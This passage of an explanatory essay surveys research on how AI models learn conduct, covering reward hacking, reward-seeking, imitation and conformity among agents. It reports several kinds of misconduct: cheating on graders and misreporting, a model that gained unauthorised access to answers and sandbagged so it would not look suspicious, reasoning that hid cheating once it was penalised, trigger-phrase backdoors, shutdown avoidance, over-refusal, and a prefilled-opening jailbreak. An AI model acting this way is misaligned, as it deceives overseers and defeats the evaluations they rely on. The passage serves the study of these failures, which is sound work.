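For example, suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and 60% of the flattering answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If a training step makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 52%, even though the grader checked only whether the answers were correct.

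Soubki and colleagues trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test.

This wasn't entirely an accident, since following suggestions did raise the score, whereas a model that guesses among four options is right only a quarter of the time. Soubki and colleagues' simpler simulation is closer to the fisherman's tap. A trait that had no effect on reward but tended to appear in good answers still became more common, though it didn't spread if no answer showed it at the start.

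### Harms that the learner never feels

Trial and error also misses harms that arrive late, as with the slow poison in the berry game, and harms that fall on someone else. A farmer whose fertiliser washes into a neighbour's well sees only a better harvest. In a village, the neighbour may complain, which gives the farmer a prompt reason to stop. An AI model in training may get no feedback except its score.

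*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes this problem in general terms. Selection among AI agents depends only on how often each action earns a reward in each situation. If an automated scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task, completing the task earns a reward in every situation, including those where a person would want the agent to stop.

An agent whose job is to free up disk space might ask before deleting a colleague's files and finish on time in 90% of cases, while another deletes them without asking and finishes on time in 95%. If agents are scored on finishing on time, the second will score higher, even though nobody wanted careless agents.

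### Cheating the grader

The careless agent at least does the task, whereas many models exploit flaws in the grading (reward hacking). OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an early example in which a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

Language models often learn to write code by trying to pass automated tests, but code can sometimes pass these tests without solving the problem. Training can then make a rare form of cheating common. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, and cheating attempts pass 95% of the time while honest ones pass 40% of the time. If each approach spreads in proportion to how often it passes, cheating makes up 43% of attempts after five rounds of training and 98% after ten.

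Stronger models still cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR reported in June 2026 that it had caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues cite studies in which models that learned one narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, then also gave harmful advice, deceived people or sabotaged safety research. Højmark and colleagues write that a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others showed that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers didn't intend can lead to such wider misconduct. They explain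 that these models start to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

One remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the cheat is allowed. If the grader rewards cheating that the instructions forbid, training teaches the model to ignore its instructions. Permitting the cheat is meant to avoid this, because a model that cheats is then still doing as it was told.

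Permission to cheat also changes which motives training rewards. An obedient model scores lower than one that cheats against instructions, but when cheating is permitted, the obedient model can cheat too and score just as well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives this as a reason training won't necessarily produce models that care mainly about their score.

However, permission doesn't fix the flaw in the grading or teach the model an honest way to do the task. Højmark and colleagues call permission a partial remedy. They cite 2026 work in which Dubiński and others found that common remedies can hide misconduct that certain contexts still trigger. A model that behaves well in ordinary tests after such training may still misbehave in situations the tests didn't cover.

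### Siding with the grader

A model can aim for a high score without cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score well and acts on that. The boat was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its developers want.

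Good behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a model is reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested for this by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of users' preferences.

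The researchers didn't simply state these preferences in the instructions, because a capable model might have realised it was being tested. They also needed the grader's preference to conflict with someone else's, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone wanted the same thing.

Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even an invented EU law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

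Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Version of the model | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

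When the later version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the earlier version did, so it wasn't simply less honest. Training seems to have made its honesty depend on what it thought would score well, much as a villager might avoid the forbidden fish only when the neighbours are watching. On a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports, the later version's honesty also varied much more with its belief about the grader than the earlier version's did.

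Højmark and colleagues also tested two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that had learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research trained them. Across three conflicts between the grader and someone else, switching the grader's supposed preference changed the original gpt-oss-120b's coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 after it had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the average rose only from 2 to 15 percentage points.

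The o3 results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker on some tasks than others. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on an open model, Olmo 3, and didn't find the effect. This could mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the method to work, and they warn that finding nothing in a new model may only mean that the documents didn't work well.

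### Why reward-seeking might spread

Reward-seeking may spread during training because it works on many kinds of task. Suppose a model practises 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own trick for getting a good score. Each trick helps with only one of them, but working out what the grader rewards could help with them all.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simple mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking is very unlikely at first, it can come to dominate if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety of tasks by roughly the same factor.

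In December 2026, van der Weij and others from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), which presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They also tested the framework on language models. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

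If the grading is sound, an honest effort to do what people want is also useful in every task, so a variety of tasks doesn't by itself favor reward-seeking over honesty. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from tasks where the grader rewards something people don't want. But sound grading doesn't remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores as well as an honest one.

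### Penalties that teach concealment

Punishing cheating works only when the grader can detect it. Suppose a shortcut gains a model 3 points, and the grader takes away 5 if the model mentions the shortcut in its written reasoning. Taking the shortcut openly then loses 2 points overall, which is worse than working honestly, but hiding it still gains 3 and scores higher than either.

Google found evidence of this in a real training run, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

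The share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of cheats also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less.

This was a small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model. But in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheats about as often as before. That is good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning cheats in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased cheating, since flawed grading alone can do that. Google gives the result as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

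Models may also hide cheating even when their reasoning is not penalised. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious.

### What trial and error does well

Despite these problems, trial and error has an important advantage over copying, because a learner can discover good behaviour that nobody has shown it. A grader only has to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than writing one.

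Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used this to train a model in 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. Another language model wrote realistic conversations for each trait and a list of what a good reply should do. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier really exists. A good reply withdraws the claim and doesn't invent another source.

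These conversations made up only 5% of the reinforcement learning. The researchers compared the resulting model with one that received the same amount of ordinary training instead. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and helpfulness, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

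Good conduct also spread to areas that the training hadn't covered. In another experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model did better on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. Misconduct learned in a narrow area had spread in a similar way in the earlier studies.

A reward-seeking model could also do well on many of these tests by guessing what they measured. But there is some evidence that the improvement wasn't only due to such guessing. When the researchers later trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the behaviour of the model with all 15 traits worsened less on alignment tests than the comparison model's did. The researchers say more work is needed to find out why.

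Trial and error can also correct mistakes that a learner has copied, as it did for the wild great tits when the rewards from their puzzle box changed. It can do the same for a language model if the grader favours the right answers. Suppose a model has copied an outdated rule and follows it in 99% of its answers. If the grader passes 95% of up-to-date answers and 40% of outdated ones, the same calculation that showed cheating taking over gives 98% up-to-date answers after ten rounds.

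Trial and error can start to correct the model only if the model sometimes gives an up-to-date answer. If it never does, the grader has nothing to reward, and someone has to show the model an example first.

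## What do AI systems learn from demonstrations of conduct?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from example replies written by people or a stronger model. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as equivalent to behaviour cloning, the simplest way to make a machine copy an expert.

### What fine-tuning rewards

A language model writes one token at a time. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the text so far. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make this sum as high as possible, averaged over the examples:

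log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ log *p*(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁)

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the example reply and *y*ⱼ is its *j*th token. The model scores best when it matches whoever wrote the examples, whether or not they behaved well.

Suppose a user asks for a colleague's home address, and the example reply begins "I can't share that". If the model gives "can't" a probability of 90%, its score for that word is the same whether the other 10% goes to "cannot", which means the same thing, or to "can", which would lead to giving away the address.

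The model also never acts during this training. When it predicts the tenth token of a reply, the nine before it come from the example. It therefore gets no feedback on the results of its own choices, as it would in reinforcement learning.

### How small errors add up

A small chance of error matters most in long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, its chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A mistake can also take the agent into a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, because experts rarely make that mistake and so rarely show how to recover from it.

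In the worst case, the agent never recovers from a mistake. With a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it spends an average of 0.53 steps in error over a 10-step task and 1.97 over a 20-step task, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the number of steps in error. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

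*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

*J* is the total cost of a task with *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and ε is the learner's error rate in situations that the expert encounters. Some tasks do reach this worst case.

Their remedy, DAgger, corrects the learner's own attempts. The learner tries the task, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The developers add these answers to the examples, retrain the learner and repeat. The extra loss then grows roughly as *uT*ε, where *u* is the most loss a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small. But if an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, even an expert may be unable to help, and the method loses much of its advantage.

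*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to language models that fix software bugs. A smaller model started each task, and a stronger one took over at a random point. In one case the smaller model spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the stronger one found and fixed it. Models trained on the stronger model's part of successful attempts fixed 13% to 14% more bugs than models trained on complete expert demonstrations.

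Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, had either a weaker or a stronger model take each turn of a task, and recorded what the stronger one would have done at every turn. A small model trained on these records solved 27.3% of a standard set of real bugs, compared with 22.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For a model twice the size, the share rose from 23.4% to 29.8%.

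Their results also show that ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of bugs for which the smaller model submitted a fix from 52% to 98%. But the share of submitted fixes that worked rose only from about 21% to 23%. The model had mostly learned to submit something, although the extra bugs it attempted may have been harder.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that the damage from errors in copying needn't grow with the square of the task's length. The number of demonstrations a learner needs doesn't depend on the task's length if total reward is on a fixed scale and the learner uses the logarithmic score above, applies one rule throughout the task and can represent the expert exactly. Longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as tasks get longer, whereas the 37% calculation assumes it stays at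 1%. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't widen the gap between learner and expert.

The condition that the learner can represent the expert is demanding. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that when it fails, errors can again grow with the length of the sequence, and that no training method that scores one token at a time fully avoids this. A small model that copies a much larger one may well be unable to represent it.

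Language models have a further problem, because their mistakes stay in the text they read. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors after seeing their own past ones. Hiding all but the most recent steps helped considerably, though this works only if the task doesn't depend on the earlier steps.

### Does copying generalise worse than trial and error?

A model can also meet an unfamiliar situation at the first step if the task differs from its examples. Chu and others argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) copes badly with such changes and reinforcement learning (RL) copes well. One of their tasks was a card game in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and the test changed the values of the face cards. According to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), fine-tuning lowered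 performance on changed versions of Chu and others' tasks by 8% to 80%, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3% to 61%.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of this gap to the training examples. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training instructions always called the moves up, down, left and right. A fine-tuned model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none when the instructions renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4.

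The researchers then gave the model the new instructions but accepted only the old commands, and it solved 93% of the puzzles. It had learned how to play but also to ignore the instructions, because they never changed during training. When the examples used many different names for the moves, the model followed new names too.

Varied names didn't help with harder puzzles. For that, the examples had to show the reasoning behind each move.

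| Training of the Qwen model | Ordinary puzzles solved | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Moves only, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Reasoning shown, fixed names | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| Reasoning shown, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

I would be wrong to read the last two rows as a clean win for copying.

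The reinforcement learning was a weak comparison, since a second model trained that way solved only 43% of the puzzles even when they were ordinary ones. In addition, the examples with reasoning came from a model that had learned these tasks by reinforcement learning.

The same is true of the best demonstrations in a later study, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning did worse at first, but it used only one correct solution to each problem, whereas reinforcement learning used eight attempts.

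Fine-tuning generalised about as well as reinforcement learning when the researchers gave it the same number of attempts, about 138,000. It generalised even better when 90% of the attempts came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. The larger sets of examples included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and these were useful on other tasks.

Fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning when it copies the results of another agent's trial and error, much as copiers in Rogers's model do well as long as others explore.

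The amount of training also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that a model trained on worked mathematics problems often got worse at other tasks before it got better. After one pass through the examples, it had improved little outside mathematics and scored lower on some tests. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44% before training to 63% on graduate-level science questions, and from 38% to 55% on a coding test. Weaker models gained much less from the same examples. They tended to copy the length of the solutions without learning useful habits such as going back to correct a mistake.

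Developers can combine imitation with trial and error. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps in some conditions and hurts in others. It also cites work that found that bugs in training software had made some rival methods look better than simply fine-tuning and then applying reinforcement learning. The choice of demonstrations can affect the reinforcement learning stage. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), starting from more varied demonstrations reduced later reward hacking.

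### Copying refusals

Puzzles and mathematics have right answers, so results on them may not apply to conduct. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on harmful requests. They fine-tuned models on sets of example replies that included safety reasoning. For reinforcement learning, they used the requests from one of these sets, STAR-1, and had a separate model score the replies that the models in training gave. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests on the AIR-Bench test.

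| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 26% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning on SafeChain examples | 25% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on STAR-1 examples | 59% | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 requests | 66% | 58% |

The choice of examples mattered much more than the choice of method. On a second safety test, reinforcement learning beat the STAR-1 examples by only two or three points out of 100. AIR-Bench also rewards refusal, so a high score doesn't show that a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Jia and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and didn't include targeted attacks.

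Reinforcement learning can teach conduct poorly if its reward is flawed. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports poor safety results from reinforcement learning alone, and suggests that models exploited weaknesses in the learned reward and defaulted to empty refusals. Adding examples of preferred and rejected replies helped.

Models can also copy refusals superficially. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) cites research finding that safety fine-tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If an attacker can write the opening of the reply, such as "Sure, here is how", the model may continue from there. Adding more refusals to the examples often makes a model safer, but also makes it turn down harmless requests. The paper proposes training the model to play a consistently safe role instead of training it on isolated refusals.

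### Learning more than the examples show

Fine-tuning can also change conduct in areas the examples don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% on a broader set, while the original model almost never did.

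The context of the examples made a large difference. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same kind of code produced almost no broad misconduct. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved mainly when the phrase was present, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

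A plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give such replies. Secretly giving a beginner dangerous code suggests ill will, while supplying it to a class doesn't. This would also fit the earlier finding that training on good conduct in health conversations improved conduct elsewhere.

Even harmless examples of cheating can lead to worse behaviour. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 examples of an assistant cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as filling a poem with the words the grader was looking for. Models trained on them also cheated on new tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. After this training, GPT-4.1 also produced fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down. These models learned to cheat from examples, unlike the models described earlier that discovered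 it through reward.

Ren and colleagues found that training models on correct worked solutions to mathematics problems made them more willing to answer harmful requests. In their reasoning, the models justified answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes". The effect was much larger when the examples included long reasoning than when they gave only a short solution, so the researchers attribute it to the habits of reasoning rather than the mathematics. A model that has learned to keep looking for a solution to a problem may also keep looking for ways to avoid refusing a request.

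Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that, unlike in the cases above, even a careful reader can't always see what the examples contain. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, with no words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning.

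Models passed on misconduct in the same way. The researchers took a model trained on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model fine-tuned on the rest still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of questions.

This generally happened only when both models started from the same or closely matched weights. The numbers had no such effect on a model from a different family, so they didn't contain a code that any model could learn. Cloud and colleagues prove a simplified version of the result. If two models start out identical and one then changes slightly, a small enough training step on the changed model's outputs moves the other in the same direction, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. Checking the examples one by one is therefore not enough when developers train a model on a related model's output.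 They also need to know how the model that wrote the examples behaves.

### Learning the reasons behind examples

If models infer a character or purpose from their examples, developers could try to supply the right explanation. OpenAI did this in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024). A model received the company's written safety rules along with a request, and wrote out how the rules applied before replying. The developers then removed the rules and fine-tuned models on the reasoning and the reply, so that the models had to recall the rules. The resulting models resisted attacks better and refused fewer harmless requests. The training also included reinforcement learning, so the improvements can't be attributed entirely to the explained examples.

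Explanations don't always change what a model learns. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to give a model a belief meant to stop reward hacking from leading to wider misconduct. Tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but when it later learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, its conduct still got worse in other ways. Telling the model during training that the cheat was allowed did reduce this wider misconduct.

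The documents could steer what the model learned when they introduced a new association, but not when they needed to override one it already had. This suggests that an explanation works better if the model doesn't already have a different one, though the study covers only one kind of misconduct and one way of explaining it.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

An agent can also try to work out the goal behind an example when no one explains it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent starts from what people do and looks for a reward that would make their behaviour sensible. It can then pursue that reward in situations where it has no example to copy.

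Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with altruism in *Culturally-attuned AI*. They had 300 people in the United States play a game in which two cooks make onion soup in separate kitchens. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further to fetch theirs. Participants could pass onions across, but this took time away from their own soup. In the first round, those who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions per soup on average, and those who identified as White shared 0.14.

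The researchers inferred a separate reward for each group. The Latino group's reward put a higher value on the other cook having an onion. This difference persisted when the researchers applied the rewards to six new kitchen layouts. In a different task, an agent with a regular salary could donate money to a poorer one. The agent with the Latino group's reward donated more often.

The researchers made the connection between onions and money for the agents, deciding by hand that "other agent has onion" was a case of "other agent has the resource". They also didn't ask people to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have differed in the same way. How a game is presented can change how people play it. The Maasai of East Africa, for example, play a standard trust game differently when researchers present it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

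People's behaviour also changed during the experiment. Those who received onions from a helpful program in the second round shared considerably more in the third than they had in the first. An agent that had learned only from the first round would not have reflected this change.

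## How much do AI agents copy one another?

The models in the last section learned from examples that developers had chosen. AI agents can also copy each other while they work, by imitating what other agents have written when it appears in their context.

### A wiki used by agents

The best record of AI agents copying one another outside a laboratory comes from a small public wiki in Germany. In May and June 2026, thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing used it to help each other with a timed test. The test asked each agent a series of similar questions about public statistics, with a wait between them. Agents that had reached the fourth question wrote down their answers for agents still on the second. Each agent ran for only an hour or two and kept no memory afterwards, so information could reach later agents only through the wiki's pages.

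*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied 1,201 usernames from this record. The record preserves what the agents wrote and what they could have read first, namely the page they were editing and a list of the latest edits. Each agent had to choose a page, a username and a wording for its message. For each choice, its chance of picking an option was close to that option's share of what it could see.

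When a page accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits, agents chose it for the next edit about a fifth of the time. Among pages with similar numbers of past users, agents were eight times as likely to choose one with ten recent edits as one with a single recent edit. Once a page had a few authors, having more made almost no difference to how likely agents were to choose it.

Agents could call themselves anything, but they built their names from only 256 different pieces, such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". If six of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about one newcomer in five used it too. When simulated newcomers copied 93% of their name pieces from recent names and invented the rest, they produced 252 different pieces.

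For wording, De Marzo and colleagues looked at 17 choices between two forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. The chance that an agent wrote the first form was

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s*,

where *s* is that form's share of the uses in view. The agent's own habits set *a*, the chance of writing the first form when only the second is visible, and *b*, the reverse. Agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and agents that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. When the page and the recent edits favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. Each page therefore became fairly consistent, but pages differed from one another.

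The finding about pages is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because agents with the same task had a reason to use the same page. Suppose a fifth of the agents had one task and wrote on its page. Even without copying, that page would make up about a fifth of recent edits, and the next agent would have a one in five chance of needing it. The evidence from names has a similar problem. "OECD" became a common piece on 20 June, but the OECD was also a source of test questions. The wording is stronger evidence of copying, since it is hard to see why a task would make an agent prefer "#4" to "R4".

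Nobody logged what the agents read, and some agents may have used more than one name. De Marzo and colleagues also don't report that agents objected to each other's wording, so these conventions count here as shared habits rather than norms. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding sites besides the wiki where agents had gathered.

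### Does watching others help?

The wiki record can't show whether agents learn better when they can copy others. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) tested this in *From Solo to Social Learning* by adapting the 2010 tournament for language models.

Ten agents played 100 rounds with 25 options, each with a fixed average payoff. In each round, an agent could look at what one peer had last chosen and earned, and then had to choose an option itself. In the original tournament, looking used up a turn, but here it only used tokens. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round and earned nothing if it ran out before choosing.

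The researchers first checked that watching others could help. They used a simple algorithm that picks the option with the highest estimated payoff, after adding a bonus for options it has rarely tried. A second version used the same kind of rule to decide whom to watch. It earned about 0.26 more per round than the version that worked alone, mainly because it found good options sooner.

The language models showed no such gain. The table compares agents that could watch their peers with agents that couldn't.

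| Model | Change in total reward | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% |

Only the last drop in reward per token was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Jha and colleagues compared groups that had used the same number of tokens, no model did significantly better or worse when it could watch peers.

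In 93% of the cases where a comparison was possible, the option that a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than the best one it had found itself. But once agents could see a few good options, they stopped trying others. Qwen agents also spent so long deciding whether to watch another agent, and which one, that they completed only 81% of their turns, compared with 98% when they worked alone.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. They reserved half of the tokens for choosing an option, and in a separate test they made agents try something new in 15% of rounds. Each change largely worked as intended, but agents with peers still didn't reliably beat agents without them.

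This resembles Rogers's result, except that natural selection set the amount of copying there, while these models already tended to copy this way before the game. The algorithm's success shows that a better way of copying was available.

In another experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised instructions for a task and could copy each other's. Again, agents that could copy did not clearly outperform agents working alone with the same resources, for either of the two models tested. By the end, all five GPT-OSS-120B agents in a group were typically using instructions that descended from a single early revision, while agents working alone ended with nearly five separate lines of descent.

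Timing mattered for the other model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Groups that spread four looks at their peers over the whole run finished 2.4 percentage points ahead of groups that took all four in the first ten rounds, when the peers had little worth copying.

Language models can also be too quick to settle on a source. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times which of two peers to give a task to. Most committed to one peer within a few rounds and stayed with it, often when it was the worse of the two.

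### Copying more than people do

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) compared AI agents with people from a 2012 experiment. In that experiment, groups of 16 people searched a grid of about 10,000 squares for high payoffs. Over 15 rounds, each person could see the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. For the comparison, the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B and two statistical search algorithms play the same game. They counted a choice as copying if it fell within three squares of any neighbour's previous choice.

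| Who searched | Choices that counted as copying | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
| Language model, usual instructions | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model, random first choice | 86% | 0.42 |
| Search algorithms | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |

The algorithms copied almost as often as the language model with its usual instructions but earned much more, so the amount of copying wasn't the main problem. He and colleagues think the language model followed its neighbours' positions without giving enough weight to their payoffs.

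That is plausible, but the measure of copying is rough. An agent that stayed on a good square near its neighbours counted as copying them in every round. The model also chose the exact centre of the grid for 7,677 of its 7,680 first choices, so an agent that just moved a square or two in the second round counted as a copier too. The people searched different grids, and the study used only one language model.

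The identical starts were more obviously harmful, because 16 agents that all look in the same place learn no more than one agent would. Adding a sentence telling the model to make its first choice at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

### When a group gets stuck

A group of conformists can hold on to a choice that its members would otherwise tend to reject.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In groups of 50, one agent at a time saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which of the two to support. The chance that it chose opinion A closely followed the formula

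*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh β(*m* + *h*)].

Here *m* is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, so it runs from −1 to 1. The number *h* is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours A, and β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

Near zero, tanh *x* is almost equal to *x*, so for a model with no leaning and a nearly even split, the formula is approximately ½(1 + β*m*). If β is 1, the agent's chance of choosing A equals the share of the group that supports A. If β is above 1, the agent's chance of choosing the option favoured by a small majority is greater than that majority's share of the group. The table shows an agent's chance of choosing B.

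| Share of group supporting B | Proportional copying | β = 2, no leaning | β = 2, leaning of 0.2 towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 83% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% |

The agents in the last column prefer A, and would choose it 69% of the time in an evenly split group. If 60% of the group starts out supporting B, only half of the next choices are for B, so support for it falls and the group moves to A. If 80% starts out supporting B, 83% of the next choices are for B, so its support grows to about 94% and tends to stay there. B needs a starting share of more than about 71% for its support to grow this way.

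This can happen only if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough. The limit is

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With β at 2, the limit is about 0.27. Agents with a stronger leaning than that return to A wherever they start.

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group could get stuck. The share was about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked these predictions by starting groups with 95% support for the opinion the model leaned against. The formula predicted well which groups would stay with that opinion.

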